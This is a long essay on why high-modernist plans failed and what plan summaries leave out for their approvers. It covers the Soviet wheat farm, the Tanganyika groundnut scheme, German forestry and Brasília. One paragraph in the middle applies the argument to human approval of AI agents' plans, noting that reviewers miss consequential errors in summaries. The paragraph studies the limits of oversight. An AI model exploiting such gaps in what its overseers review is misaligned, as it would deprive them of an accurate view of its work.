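# High-modernist planning failures and what plan summaries leave out

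## What is a legible plan, and why ask what it leaves out?

In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, governments used plans to remake forests, cities and farms on a very large scale. Such a plan reduces a place to measurable things, such as acres, yields, building plots and machine hours. Some of the schemes failed badly. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott counts the collectivization of Russian farming and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers among the great human tragedies of the twentieth century. Part of his explanation is that the plans left out knowledge they needed to succeed, much of which local people had and planners did not. If he is right, anyone who has to approve a plan from a description of it may face the same problem.

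### A wheat farm on paper

In December 1928 three Americans met in a Chicago hotel room to plan a mechanized wheat farm in the Soviet Union. They had been invited to lay out some 500,000 acres of virgin land, and by Scott's account they worked out the fields, workforce, machines and crop rotations in two weeks. Two of them, the agricultural economist M. L. Wilson and Harold Ware, who knew the Soviet Union well, wrote a work plan and sent it to the Soviet government before the trip. The historian Deborah Fitzgerald describes its contents in *Who Is Developing Whom?*

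A large part of the plan was a seasonal program for four units of 2,500 acres each, which listed a task, dates, an implement and a number of tractor hours for each field. From 1 to 8 June, two tractors would cultivate field 2, for 147 tractor hours in all. From 10 to 20 August, three tractors would work field 4 with a disc plow, for 292 tractor hours. An official in Moscow could check these figures by hand. In August, each tractor would have to run for a little under ten hours a day over ten days, which sounds feasible. But the same arithmetic shows that the schedule was tight. If one tractor broke down at the start, the other two would need about fifteen days at the same pace.

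The official could not work out whether three tractors would be running near Rostov-on-Don on 10 August. Wilson and Ware made few allowances for the difficulty of doing things on time in the Soviet Union. According to Fitzgerald, they recommended virtually the same system that Wilson recommended to farmers in Montana, and they treated the job as a technical problem they could solve without considering social, political or cultural conditions. They had some reason to, since the northern Caucasus was dry, flat and almost treeless, much like Montana. Fitzgerald thinks they were testing a hypothesis in which they had a great deal of confidence, and she does not accuse them of bad faith.

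The resulting farm, Verblud, covered 375,000 acres. It grew large quantities of wheat in its early years, but Scott calls it an abject economic failure. He blames its context, meaning its particular soils, weather, roads, administrative habits and work skills. He does not examine these causes one by one, so the case illustrates what the plan left out but is weaker evidence that the omission caused the failure.

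### Descriptions, approvers and strangers

Wilson and Ware's program is an example of a plan description, meaning the maps, tables, sketches or text that present a plan to its approver. The approver is the person or body that accepts or rejects the plan, usually based on its description. In this case, it was the Soviet government.

A plan often has several approvers, and some see less of it than others. In 1946 a British mission spent nine weeks in East Africa and wrote a report in favour of growing peanuts ("groundnuts") in what is now mainland Tanzania. The report proposed 107 units covering 3.21 million acres, at a capital cost of £24 million (Esselborn 2013, *Environment, Memory, and the Groundnut Scheme*). *‘The Poison of the Official Pen…’* (2022), a chapter from Nicholas Westcott's history of the scheme, describes how the Minister of Food, John Strachey, read the bulky report on a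 train journey to Wales and was won over by the time he got back to London. Departments then argued for three months before the Cabinet decided. Parliament was given only a few lines. According to Hansard, the government announced on 5 February 1947 that it would clear and develop "some 3¼ million acres" and told members where to find the full report, so those who didn't look it up knew little more than the acreage.

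Plans for a place depend on records of it. Legibility, Scott's central term, is the degree to which an outsider, such as an official, can read, count and compare a place or population from those records. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), his essay for Cato Unbound, gives the example of a small road in Connecticut that joins the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so locals know from the name where it goes, which is the most useful fact about it. But four other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. If you were hurt in a crash on this road, you would want the ambulance dispatcher to have the state's name for it, Route 77.

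A cadastral map shows land parcels and their boundaries so that officials can tax the owners. It does for fields what Route 77 does for roads. The map is blank inside each boundary. A buyer would care more about the soil, the crops and the distance to market, but judging those takes skill and invites fraud, and the answers keep changing. Any competent surveyor can measure a boundary, and the method is the same everywhere. Villagers hardly needed such a map, since they already knew who held the meadow by the river and what its fodder was worth. It was useful to people at a distance. In 1607 the English surveyor John Norden promoted his services to landowners by promising that a lord could see his whole manor from his chair.

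States used such records to tax and conscript, but they need them just as much to help people. A government that cannot find its people cannot vaccinate all of them or direct relief to the poor. Records from many places can also reveal what no local observer knows. Scott credits a network of sample hospitals with letting the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta first identify Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. He also describes a map that Amsterdam's statistics office produced in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, on which each dot represented ten Jews. The map and lists of residents guided the round-up of the city's Jewish population, and the occupiers eventually deported 65,000 people. Scott remarks that the same information could in principle have been used to feed them.

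Scott lists five traits that official facts tend to share, whatever their purpose: they cover only what interests officials, they exist in documents, they are static, they aggregate many cases, and they follow a standard. These traits suggest what the facts will leave out. A static record misses whatever changes between surveys. An average leaves out the variation around it, and farmers rarely get the average harvest, rainfall or price, though officials set a fixed tax as if they did.

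### When the map remakes the place

Scott accepts that nobody can sensibly fault a map for lacking detail unless the detail is necessary to the map's function. A city map that showed every pothole, for example, would be useless. The omissions start to cause problems when someone powerful acts on the map.

From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, a proxy for size that an assessor could count without going in or measuring anything. Peasants responded by building with as few openings as possible, and Scott reports that the effects on their health lasted for more than a century. Land registers had wider effects, because courts and police enforce them. On a large Norwegian farm, each household held a share of the farm's value rather than a particular plot, so a cadastral map could not show what each household owned. States generally dealt with such mismatches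 by imposing a property system that fitted the map. Similarly, German foresters replanted woodland as even-aged rows of a single species, which their tables could describe.

This makes an omission more serious. A well left off a tourist map is still there for people to use, but if a resettlement plan leaves it out, officials may move a village away from its water. People do resist such plans, and then the official records no longer match what people do. When reformers in tsarist Russia tried to turn scattered strips of land into compact farms, some peasants registered the change and went on farming their strips as before.

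### Scott's four conditions

Officials had simplified for centuries without trying to redesign whole societies. Scott calls the ambition to do so high modernism. High modernists were very confident that experts at the centre could redesign society and nature on scientific lines. Scott describes this confidence as a faith that borrowed the authority of science, and he finds it on both the left and the right. His examples include Lenin, the architect Le Corbusier, the New York planner Robert Moses and the Shah of Iran. High modernists also tended to judge order by eye, so they considered a city or farm efficient if it looked geometrical.

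Scott thinks that a full disaster requires four things at once:

- administrative simplification, which makes a society legible and so gives the state the capacity to redesign it;
- high-modernist ideology, which supplies the desire;
- an authoritarian state that is willing and able to use force to carry the design out;
- a civil society too weak to resist, as after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse, and sometimes under colonial rule.

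(In a later chapter he counts three, because he treats the drive for administrative order as part of high modernism.) He holds that all four are necessary for catastrophe, and he regards simplification by itself as an ordinary tool of government. High modernism could even do good in parliamentary countries, where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens.

These conditions explain how a state can push a bad plan through at full scale, but Scott has a separate argument for why the plan was bad. He says any formal scheme depends on informal practices that its designers have not described and that the scheme cannot create. His example is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt production by following the written rules exactly. The rules leave out, among other things, the practical know-how that people gain by experience in a place or trade, which he calls by the Greek word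 mētis.

Scott expects to be read as romanticizing local custom or rejecting the state, and he denies both. He argues only that formal schemes cannot do without some practical knowledge, and he grants that this knowledge often comes bound up with domination, monopoly and exclusion. He sees the state as the basis of people's freedoms as well as their unfreedoms, and outside the extreme cases he wants people to weigh an intervention's benefits against its drawbacks. He does not offer the free market as a cure either, since large companies simplify at least as heavily as governments do, though only when it is profitable. In *Beyond “the State” and Failed Schemes* (2005), the anthropologist Tania Li draws attention to social reformers, scientists and non-governmental agencies, who also set out to improve other people's lives.

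AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, now often write a plan first and let a person correct or approve it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use such agents, found developers treating the plan as a faithful proxy for the agent's work, because checking a plan takes much less effort than reviewing the code. *AgentClick* (2026) presents a tool that lets people revise a long plan before the agent starts on it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed people a list of an agent's steps with summaries in between, and the participants still missed small errors that had large effects. They were checking steps rather than approving a plan, and it remains an open question whether AI-made plans leave out the kind of knowledge that was missing from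 the wheat program. But a person who has only a short summary of a long AI-made plan to approve is in much the same position as the official in Moscow.

### Three claims in one

The general worry, which we can call the omission claim, is that descriptions written for a plan's approvers systematically leave out the knowledge the plan's success depends on. It conflates three claims that need different evidence.

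1. Every summary omits something.
2. What summaries omit is predictable. It tends to be local, to involve interactions, or to change slowly.
3. Those omissions caused the schemes to fail.

Claim 1 is true almost by definition, and on its own it is no objection to any plan. By Scott's own standard for maps, a description is inadequate when it lacks something the plan needs to work.

Claim 2 is more interesting and needs two definitions. An interaction is an effect that two or more parts of a system produce only in combination. A slow variable is a condition, such as soil fertility, that changes too gradually to show within a plan's reporting period. If omissions are mostly of these two kinds, an approver can ask about each kind directly, whereas if they were random, the approver could do little except ask for a longer description.

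The wheat plan only partly supports claim 2. It left out local conditions, as the claim predicts, but it included many interactions. Wilson rotated winter wheat, spring wheat and fallow because growing wheat on the same land every year tended to dry out the soil. Leaving land fallow meant that a farm had to be bigger, a bigger farm needed machines, and paying for the machines took more wheat. He also warned that the whole cost advantage would begin to disappear if the farm used small tractors. But he neglected the interactions between the machines and the people and institutions around them. Perhaps planners omit whatever lies outside their training, whether or not it is local or slow. This explanation competes with claim 2, and the two predict different omissions by a soil scientist or an engineer.

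Claim 3 is the hardest to establish, because a plan can omit something important and still fail for another reason. Thomas Campbell's wheat farm in Montana covered about 95,000 acres and impressed Soviet visitors so much that they offered him a million acres to repeat it in the Soviet Union. According to Scott, a drought in the farm's second year and the end of a government price support the year after caused it to collapse, which cost J. P. Morgan $1 million. Differences in soil and a shortage of skilled workers also hurt the farm, and a plan might miss local facts like these, but knowing more about the soil would not have kept the price of wheat up.

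A historian who wanted to blame a failure on an omission would have to show that someone had the missing knowledge at the time, that it did not reach whoever approved the plan, and that the plan would have gone better if it had. Sometimes the knowledge did reach the people in charge. The novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin to warn him that peasants along the Don were close to starvation, and Stalin replied that the peasants were waging a quiet war against Soviet power.

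## How did German foresters turn a forest into a table, and did the omissions harm the forest?

Scott begins his book with German forestry and treats it as a model for his later cases of cities, farms and villages. In his account, officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony reduced their forests to tables of timber, and their successors replanted the forests to fit the tables. He says the new woods then grew badly because the tables left out soil, insects and fungi. There is good evidence for the tables and the replanting, but the bad growth is harder to establish, and foresters have argued about it for a hundred years.

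### From coloured nails to a budget

When the Seven Years' War ended in 1763, many German officials thought their states were running short of wood, which households, ironworks and glassworks all burned. The war and years of neglect had left many forests in poor condition, and reports of rising prices sustained the fear of a shortage. The officials who took on the problem had often studied cameral science, which German universities taught to prepare students to manage a prince's finances. They wanted to know how much a forest could earn each year without being depleted.

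The treasury wanted to know the amount of wood, but the usual method gave it only an area. A forester estimated how many years the trees needed between fellings, divided the forest into that many equal plots and cut one plot a year. This method relied on equal areas holding equal amounts of wood. It worked reasonably well for coppice, the low growth that foresters cut back every few years, but in tall old timber the amount of wood varies much more from plot to plot.

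Around 1760 Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony who had learned his trade by experience, began to promote a way of estimating the wood in a forest by counting its trees. His assistants walked through the forest side by side, a few yards apart, carrying birch nails in several colours. Each man looked to the same side, judged the size of every tree he passed and marked it with a nail of the matching colour. At the end of the day they subtracted the nails left in each colour from the number they had started with to get the number of trees in each size class. Beckmann knew roughly how much wood a tree of each class yielded, so he could multiply these yields by the counts to estimate the total.

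Here is a small invented example, in which the men set out with 1,000 nails of each of three colours.

| Size class | Nails left | Trees | Cubic feet per tree | Cubic feet in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 400 | 600 | 16 | 9,600 |
| Medium | 700 | 300 | 44 | 13,200 |
| Large | 900 | 100 | 94 | 9,400 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 32,200 |

Beckmann took his figures per tree from experience. The figures in this example come from geometry, which Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor in the forest service of Saxony-Gotha, applied to the problem in the 1760s. Oettelt treated a tree as a cone, so its volume is one third of π times the radius squared times the height. A tree 2 feet across at the base and 90 feet tall holds about 94 cubic feet of wood, while a tree 1 foot across and 60 feet tall holds about 16. Most foresters at the time valued trees in proportion to their diameter, which would make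 the large tree worth twice as much as the small one, although it holds six times as much wood.

People sold firewood in stacks, which contain air as well as wood. To find out how much air, Oettelt measured a stack, had the wood chopped into small pieces and measured the pieces. A stack of about 110 cubic feet contained 14 to 18 cubic feet of empty space, or roughly 15 percent. (Another forester, Carl Wilhelm Hennert, found the same quantity by pouring water into a box full of wood.) A stack therefore holds about 94 cubic feet of solid wood, and the forest in the example would make about 343 stacks. A forester who forgot the air would have predicted 293. At an invented price of 2 thalers a stack, the wood is worth about 685 thalers.

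A treasury that cut down the whole forest would have nothing to cut the next year. Georg Ludwig Hartig, one of the founders of forestry science, stated the aim of sustained yield as a rule: "always deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood." If sample measurements suggest that the forest in the example grows by 1.5 percent a year, its owner can take 483 cubic feet, or about five stacks, annually and earn ten thalers a year from the thousand trees.

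That income was roughly what the people at the top saw. Local foresters handed in their journals every quarter, a supervisor compiled and summarized them, and a commission of finance officials reviewed and summarized them again. Hartig's younger brother, also a forester, thought a great merit of the system was that one could see the balance of any forest, district or province at a glance. In the omission claim's terms, the balance sheet was the plan description, and the court officials who relied on it were the approvers.

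### A forest of standard trees

Measuring real trees took a long time, so foresters used the *Normalbaum*, or standard tree, a calculated average for trees of a given kind. They collected these averages in "experience tables". A forester could look up the height and girth of a typical sixty-year-old pine on good soil, for example, to find how much wood it contained. Assistants practised until they could recall the right entry when they saw a tree. Heinrich Cotta ran a forestry school and in 1804 published the most widely read account of the method. He thought the only certain way to measure a tree was to chop it up, but he preferred the trained eye to Oettelt's cones because branches and other irregularities made the geometry inaccurate.

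The tables also saved a lot of walking. Beckmann's men had to pass every tree they counted, while later foresters measured a sample plot and multiplied. Scott describes Beckmann himself using a sample plot, but foresters seem to have come to rely on sampling later. Johann Hossfeld, who taught mathematics at forestry schools, argued that counting a whole forest might take one observer several years, while a dozen or so careful observations would be enough. He said that nature makes no leaps. He and Cotta expected the differences between individual trees to cancel out in the total.

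A table that is inaccurate for single trees can still give an accurate total for a forest if its errors are independent of each other. Suppose a table is typically out by 30 percent for a single tree, too high for some and too low for others at random. Over 1,000 trees of similar size, the error in the total will be about 30 percent divided by the square root of 1,000, or a little under 1 percent. But the tables generally left out differences between regions. If a table overstates growth by 20 percent on cold, wet soil, it does so for every tree on that soil, and the total will be 20 percent too high however many trees the forester counts. Drought, smoke and beetles also act on many trees at once, so their effects do not cancel.

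Predicting growth was harder than measuring wood. Planning for a sustained yield requires an estimate of how fast a forest will grow over a century or more, which nobody can measure in advance. Foresters extrapolated from sample plots and graded the soil as good, average or bad. Cotta warned that no algebraic formula could supply the growth rates, and he designed plans that a forester could adjust to local conditions. Writers on the subject admitted that a forest's future depended on a thousand accidents. Hartig was more dogmatic. He wanted assessors to leave out "arbitrary" details of nature that might distract them, and he published a fold-out plan that ran into the twenty-first century. That is about two and a half rotations, if a stand is felled eighty years after planting.

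### Planting the table

The first tables described existing forests, but during the nineteenth century foresters began to grow forests that were easier to describe. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. A stand of spruces of the same age and size closely matched a table's column of standard trees. According to Scott, broadleaf species such as oak and beech had made up about three quarters of the old forests, but conifers came to cover most of the land.

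The foresters had good reasons to plant uniform stands of Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and sells well. Scott writes that they first saw it as a way to restore overused woods, and that few of them went back to mixtures because the first crop was so profitable. Domestic wood supplies recovered. Uniform stands also let less skilled crews work from written rules, and let foresters test the effect of fertilizer or weeding while most other conditions stayed the same. The plans did account for some interactions between stands. Cotta laid out his forest like a chessboard, and a forester could use the layout to order the fellings so that older stands sheltered younger ones from the prevailing wind.

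Local people lost a great deal. Peasants had fed leaves to their cattle, grazed animals under the trees, gathered fruit, kindling and bedding, and made medicines from bark and roots. The treasury earned nothing from most of this, and the tables did not record it. Scott calls the single-species forest a disaster for peasants. He does not measure their losses, but a spruce plantation was almost certainly a poor place to feed cattle.

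Still, officials had not simply overlooked these uses. Scott says in a note that states typically tried to control or extinguish practices that interfered with their own management. An extra column for grazing would have recorded something officials were already trying to stop. The peasants' losses are therefore weak evidence for the omission claim, which concerns knowledge that a plan needs for its own success. The test of that claim is whether the omissions damaged the timber.

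### Did the second crop shrink?

Scott quotes a loss of 20 to 30 percent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. He took the figure from Chris Maser's *The Redesigned Forest*, which quotes a 1968 report by the German forester Richard Plochmann, *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany*.

Plochmann also explained how the loss could happen. Spruce has shallow roots, but the first spruces on a site could root down the deep channels left by the old broadleaf trees and feed on the mild humus from broadleaf litter. By the second generation the soil had become more compact, so the roots stayed near the surface and reached fewer nutrients. Spruce needles rot slowly, and they built up into a raw, acid humus. The acids leached the soil and impoverished the life in it, which made the next layer of needles rot even more slowly.

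On this account, soil fertility fits the omission claim because it changes slowly. The first crop looks excellent because it uses up fertility that centuries of mixed forest had stored, so a forester who records only timber will see the problem one rotation too late.

The mechanism is plausible, but the figure is poorly supported. In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann calls the drop well known and frequently observed but offers no measurements. Scott says he confirmed the general pattern with David Smith, a forestry professor at Yale. But in another note he says that three rotations can take two hundred years, and that the results of the third are not yet known for most forests today.

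An older and more specific report comes from Saxony, where in 1923 the forest scientist Wiedemann described large areas of second- and third-generation spruce that were growing poorly and looked unhealthy. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, the forestry consultant Julian Evans summarizes the long dispute that followed, in which researchers blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive forestry in general. (He puts the stands in "lower Saxony", but Wiedemann's title refers to the middle and lower altitudes of Saxony's state forests.) Evans thinks it is now clear that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on sites that did not suit it. If he is right, the tables left out important differences between sites, but spruce on a suitable site need not have exhausted its soil.

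FAO's review *Evidence of productivity changes* reports that later investigations in Europe did not confirm an extensive decline. It also says the older literature may look so gloomy because researchers mostly compared successive generations of trees where someone was already worried about the yield, and had little reason to measure stands that were doing well. Plochmann's figure of 20 to 30 percent could be accurate for the stands that worried foresters but wrong for German spruce as a whole.

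Some of the best measurements, however, come from southwestern Sweden, where the second generation of spruce grew better than the first. Foresters there kept records from permanent plots in a very uniform area of about 100 hectares (250 acres) that had been forest for hundreds of years. The records cover 22 units of first-generation spruce, which grew mainly between 1880 and 1919, and 17 units of second-generation spruce, which grew mainly between 1950 and 1989. By age forty, the second generation had produced 40 percent more wood than the first, and its dominant trees were about 20 percent taller.

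So a second crop of spruce can be much bigger than the first. But the Swedish plots do not show that the first crop left the soil unharmed. From 1950 onwards, more nitrogen reached these forests from the air. It acted as a fertilizer and was probably one of the main causes of the faster growth, which could have hidden a decline in the soil. The comparison also stops at forty years, about halfway through a typical rotation.

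Growth records across the region have the same problem. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2018), in *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests*, took wood samples from the oldest experimental plots in Central Europe and found that stands have grown faster since 1870. They attribute this to warmer weather, longer growing seasons and other effects of a changing climate. Pretzsch and del Río also attribute the changes in growth to climate and deposition from the air, not to anything foresters did. FAO adds better planting stock and the end of litter raking, the old practice of clearing fallen leaves and needles from the forest floor. Litter raking harmed tree growth, so at least one of the local uses that disappeared had itself been depleting the soil.

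Trees now grow faster, but their wood has become less dense, as the title of Pretzsch and colleagues' paper indicates. A cubic metre of wood now has less mass, so a table of volumes would overstate the gain. The old tables are also a poor basis for comparing generations, because they describe stands that grow under constant environmental conditions, as Röhle (1997) points out in *Änderung von Bonität und Ertragsniveau in südbayerischen Fichtenbeständen*. When a stand does better or worse than its table, the cause could be the soil, the weather or the air.

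Plantations outside Europe help separate the effect of growing one species from that of treating the soil badly, because their rotations are much shorter. In South Australia, the second crop of Monterey pine was about 30 percent less productive than the first. Researchers traced this mainly to weeds and to burning and other site preparation, which destroyed organic matter. Foresters changed their methods and planted better stock, and FAO reports that later crops, still of a single pine species, now grow substantially better than the first.

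Evans followed three generations of pine in the Usutu Forest in Swaziland (now Eswatini), a monoculture of 62,000 hectares. On granite soils, which cover most of the forest, the third crop averaged 326 cubic metres per hectare at thirteen or fourteen years old, compared with 294 for the second. On the 13 percent of the forest with phosphate-poor soils, yields fell between the first and second crops and then held steady. China has had worse results with Chinese fir. Reported yields there fell by about 10 percent in the second crop and by up to a further 40 percent in the third, on sites where people burn the debris or carry away nearly everything that grows.

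These cases suggest that leaving the soil's organic matter out of a plan does reduce timber yields, sometimes by a lot, but that monoculture doesn't make the loss inevitable. They also show that the length of a rotation affects how soon foresters can correct their mistakes. The Australians could correct their methods within a few decades, while a German forester would have had to wait 160 years for two crops of spruce. A later section considers whether anyone knew about soil depletion early enough to warn the planners.

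### Pure stands against mixtures

Foresters disagreed about pure stands from the start, and the two men most responsible for the tables were on opposite sides. Pretzsch (2005), in *Diversity and Productivity in Forests*, quotes both. Hartig believed that conifers and broadleaf trees impede each other's growth, and in 1804 he recommended converting mixed stands of the two into pure ones wherever circumstances allowed. In 1828 Cotta called the urge to plant pure stands everywhere an old and highly detrimental prejudice. He argued that different species use different resources and that insects and storms can do less damage in a mixed stand.

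Others also objected. Mölder (2017) describes how, in Schleswig-Holstein in 1815, August Niemann opposed converting broadleaf woods to conifers because it would change the whole natural character of a region. In the 1830s and 1840s, Edmund von Berg argued for keeping broadleaf woods in Hanover. By the end of the century, more people supported Karl Gayer because of the damage to single-species forests. Gayer wanted foresters to go back to nature and claimed that mixed forests produced more timber, and more valuable timber.

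Neither side had much data. Forest research stations started long-term trials in the 1870s, and the first results disappointed the supporters of mixtures because pure spruce produced far more than any mixture on many sites. Wiedemann, who had reported the sick spruce stands of Saxony, was among those who found this. According to Pretzsch, spruce and Douglas fir have produced two to four times as much dry wood by age fifty as other commercial species.

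On a site where pure spruce would produce 800 tonnes per hectare and pure beech 480, a half-and-half mixture would produce 640 tonnes if the two species did not affect each other. That is 20 percent less than pure spruce. To match pure spruce, mixing would have to add another 160 tonnes per hectare, and Pretzsch knows of no case where mixing spruce and beech does that.

But the result depends on the site. Pretzsch compared mixed and pure stands at age 100 in nine experimental areas, which ranged from cool, wet, acid ground in southern Bavaria to warm, dry, chalky ground further north. On typical spruce sites, adding beech cut production to as little as 70 percent of pure spruce. On the best beech sites, the mixture produced up to 130 percent. Even there it never beat a pure stand of the better species, so if volume is all you want, and nothing goes wrong, the best plan is to find out which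 species suits the site and plant only that. (Some other combinations do better. In the Salzburg region, mixtures of larch and spruce outproduced pure stands of either.)

How well Hartig's rule worked therefore depended on the site. Ignoring regional variation can do quite a lot of harm. On the best beech sites, a forester who followed a general rule in favour of spruce could get 100 tonnes where a mixture would have produced 130.

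The trials also underrepresent damaged stands, because researchers usually abandon a plot after a storm or an insect attack and keep measuring the plots that escaped. Pretzsch warns that the results hold only for more or less undisturbed stands. The results therefore favour whichever species is most productive when undisturbed, even if storms or insects later kill it.

When he looked at disturbances directly, mixed stands did better than pure ones. On a mixed plot at Schongau in Bavaria, spruce growth fell sharply in the drought of 1976, but beech was much less sensitive and could partly compensate. Mixed stands also maintained their production after thinning halved their density, whereas heavy thinning reduced the growth of pure spruce. In a simulation of a site in the Bavarian foothills, temperatures 2°C higher and 10 percent less rain in the growing season reduced spruce production by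 more than 10 percent. Replacing 30 percent of the spruce with beech could make up the loss.

### Smoke, drought and beetles

Scott says, without giving a source, that the word *Waldsterben* (forest death) entered German to describe the worst of the plantations that failed in their second generation. The word is much better known from the 1980s, when many Germans feared that air pollution was killing their forests, and that seems the more reliable account of the word's origin. The two accounts overlap, because some of the forests that pollution killed were plantations.

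The clearest case is in the Ore Mountains of Saxony. Smelter smoke was already harming trees around Freiberg, at the foot of the mountains, by the mid-nineteenth century. Hering and Irrgang (2005), in *Conversion of substitute tree species stands and pure spruce stands*, report that about 90 square kilometres of spruce died in the mountains between 1962 and 1991. They blame sulphur dioxide from power stations burning brown coal, combined with extreme weather on the upper slopes. But they say the damage became catastrophic because foresters had planted spruce well beyond the high ground where it grows naturally. Even more spruce stood in pure stands lower down, where mixed broadleaf forest had grown before.

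Hartig and Cotta could not have accounted for twentieth-century power stations in their tables, but they could have recorded which trees had grown on a slope before anyone cleared it. Those records would not have prevented the pollution, though they might have left less spruce exposed to it. The loss came from an interaction in the strict sense, since it depended on the smoke, the weather and the choice of species together.

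Drought works in a similar way. In *Growth dynamics in a changing environment*, Spiecker followed nine spruce plots in the northern Black Forest for 39 years. Yearly growth ranged from under 10 cubic metres per hectare in 1948 to over 20 in 1971, and it fell on all nine plots at the end of the 1940s and again in the mid-1970s. An index of drought over the preceding five years explained about 65 percent of the variation. Across the public forests of the Black Forest, more trees dried out or died from insect attack after dry periods. An average growth rate hides all of this. Including more spruce plots in the average would not have smoothed out the swings, because the plots have their bad years at the same time.

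Germany suffered much larger losses from 2018 onwards, when drought and storms weakened or felled the spruce and bark beetles multiplied in it. Riedel (2024), in *Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory*, reports that spruce lost 460,000 hectares between 2012 and 2022, about a sixth of its area. It now covers 2.3 million hectares, and pine has overtaken it as Germany's most common tree. The volume of standing spruce fell by 18 percent in the five years after 2017. Many of the losses were in low mountain ranges such as the Harz, the Thuringian Forest and, again, the Ore Mountains.

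The damage also affects the climate and the timber industry. Riedel calculates that German forests have released more carbon than they absorbed since 2017, mainly because of these losses and slower growth. Spruce is the timber industry's main source of added value, according to Bundeswaldinventur's *Quo vadis spruce*, an analysis of the previous inventory. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) forecasts plenty of spruce timber until 2035 and about half the present stocks and supply from 2050.

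The eighteenth-century tables don't explain all of this. The average German spruce was 68 years old in 2012, which puts its planting in the 1940s, more than a century after Cotta and Hartig wrote. The droughts were exceptional, and climate change is making such conditions more likely. Broadleaf trees are also at risk. In Saxony, SMUL's *Waldzustandsbericht 2025* (2025), the environment ministry's report on forest condition, classes 74 percent of oaks as clearly damaged. The ministry attributes their weakened state to long periods of warm, dry weather. Beech looks healthier, with 38 percent of trees undamaged, but SMUL notes that its sample consists largely of beech stands at middle altitudes, where the drought was milder.

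Between 2012 and 2022, the volume of spruce in Germany fell by about 190 million cubic metres, but beech gained 46.5 million, oak 48.1 million and pine 23.6 million. The country as a whole had a mix of species, though many individual hillsides did not, and its total stock of timber in 2022 was about the same as ten years earlier.

The best evidence of harm is for planting species on sites that did not suit them. Evans's reading of the Saxon decline, Pretzsch's trials and the Ore Mountains all provide such evidence. In *A Moving Target*, Kahle, Hansen and Spiecker (2004) find the same pattern across Europe, where wood production rose while foresters shifted to species that did not suit their sites and took on higher risks. There is also good evidence that planners did harm by leaving out the risk that one cause would hit every tree in a stand at once. The evidence on soil exhaustion is weaker.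 It clearly happens on some sites and under some methods, but nobody has shown that it cut German spruce production in general by 20 to 30 percent.

Site suitability is local knowledge, as the omission claim predicts. Shared risk is a different sort of omission, because a planner could allow for droughts or beetles without knowing which was coming. A later section takes up the calculation needed to judge whether either omission would have changed an approver's decision. Cotta's warning about storms and insects had been available for more than a century when foresters planted spruce in the 1940s. Those foresters could also read trials in which pure spruce had higher yields, but researchers had usually excluded plots damaged by storms and insects.

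## What did the plan of Brasília show its judges, and what did the city turn out to need?

The judges who chose the plan of Brasília read the plan itself and wrote down why they liked it, whereas court officials in Germany saw their forests only through summaries of summaries. In March 1957 the judges picked the layout of Brazil's new capital from 26 entries. The winning entry, by the architect Lúcio Costa, was a short report illustrated with sketches. The government inaugurated the city in 1960, and within twenty years most of the capital's people lived in places that Costa had not drawn. We can therefore compare what the judges saw, what they noticed was missing and what went wrong later.

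### Twenty-three points and fifteen sketches

The 2018 edition of Costa's *Relatório do Plano Piloto de Brasília* reprints the competition rules and the jury's verdict along with his entry. The rules required only a map of the basic layout, at a scale of 1:25,000, and a report to justify it. Entrants could add, if they were able to, estimates of the water, power and transport the city would need, a programme for building it in stages, and a scheme for providing everyone with work. So the organizers had thought of several questions that later caused trouble, but they didn't require entrants to address them.

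Novacap, the state company in charge of building the city, told entrants to plan for at most 500,000 people. The planning commission that issued the competition rules offered them maps of drainage, geology, soils and land use, detailed contour maps, and a report on the climate and water supply. Entrants therefore had plenty of local knowledge about the land, but nobody could survey the future residents, who still lived elsewhere.

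Costa's entry consisted of 23 numbered points and 15 small sketches, which fill fewer than twenty pages of the modern edition. Time's *Kubitschek's Brasilia* reported that he used five sheets of paper while his rivals submitted blueprints and models. One prize-winning team drew a green belt, a cooperative centre for farmers and a typical neighbourhood, according to the picture credits in Braga (2024), a dissertation on the seven winning plans. Costa gave no figures for population, dwellings or costs. He apologized for this and said he didn't even have an office. He argued that a summary would be enough to show a good idea and would let the jury reject a bad one quickly.

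His idea began with two lines crossing at right angles. Government buildings would stand along one of them, the Monumental Axis. He bent the other to suit the slope and drainage of the site, and made it a highway with housing on both sides. Banks, offices, hotels, theatres and sports grounds each got their own sector near the Monumental Axis.

Most people would live in superblocks, large squares each surrounded by a belt of trees and containing lawns and apartment buildings. Costa suggested six-storey buildings raised on pillars so that people could walk underneath. Children could reach primary school without crossing traffic. Every four superblocks would share a church, secondary schools, a cinema and shops. Ramps and underpasses would replace intersections, so drivers would never need to stop at a corner.

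### Why the jury liked a short plan

The jurors thought many of the other entries were overdeveloped. Costa's looked sketchy, but they wrote that it covered everything they needed to know at that stage and left out everything irrelevant. They praised it as clear, direct and easy to grasp. Miranda (2007) recounts in the newspaper *Correio Braziliense* that William Holford, the British planner on the jury, later told Costa he could not find one unnecessary word on a second reading. According to *The Competition for Brasilia's Pilot Plan* (2010), Holford exclaimed "I enjoyed it!" when he announced the result.

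The jurors admitted that they faced a conflict between entries that worked better as cities and entries that were more satisfying as compositions. They decided to look for unity and grandeur, and called Costa's plan a work of art. They commended the firm of M. M. M. Roberto for its broad research on regional development and its thorough studies of economic and administrative problems, and the firm shared the third and fourth prizes with another team.

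The jurors were choosing a general structure, and it makes sense to do that before calculating the size of the water pipes. The plan's brevity may not have decided the matter. The architect Oscar Niemeyer, a juror, was Costa's former student and had worked with him on a famous ministry building in Rio de Janeiro. Not everyone agreed with the choice. Miranda describes a separate vote for merging ten of the entries into a single plan, and the delegate of Brazil's Institute of Architects did not sign the jury's report.

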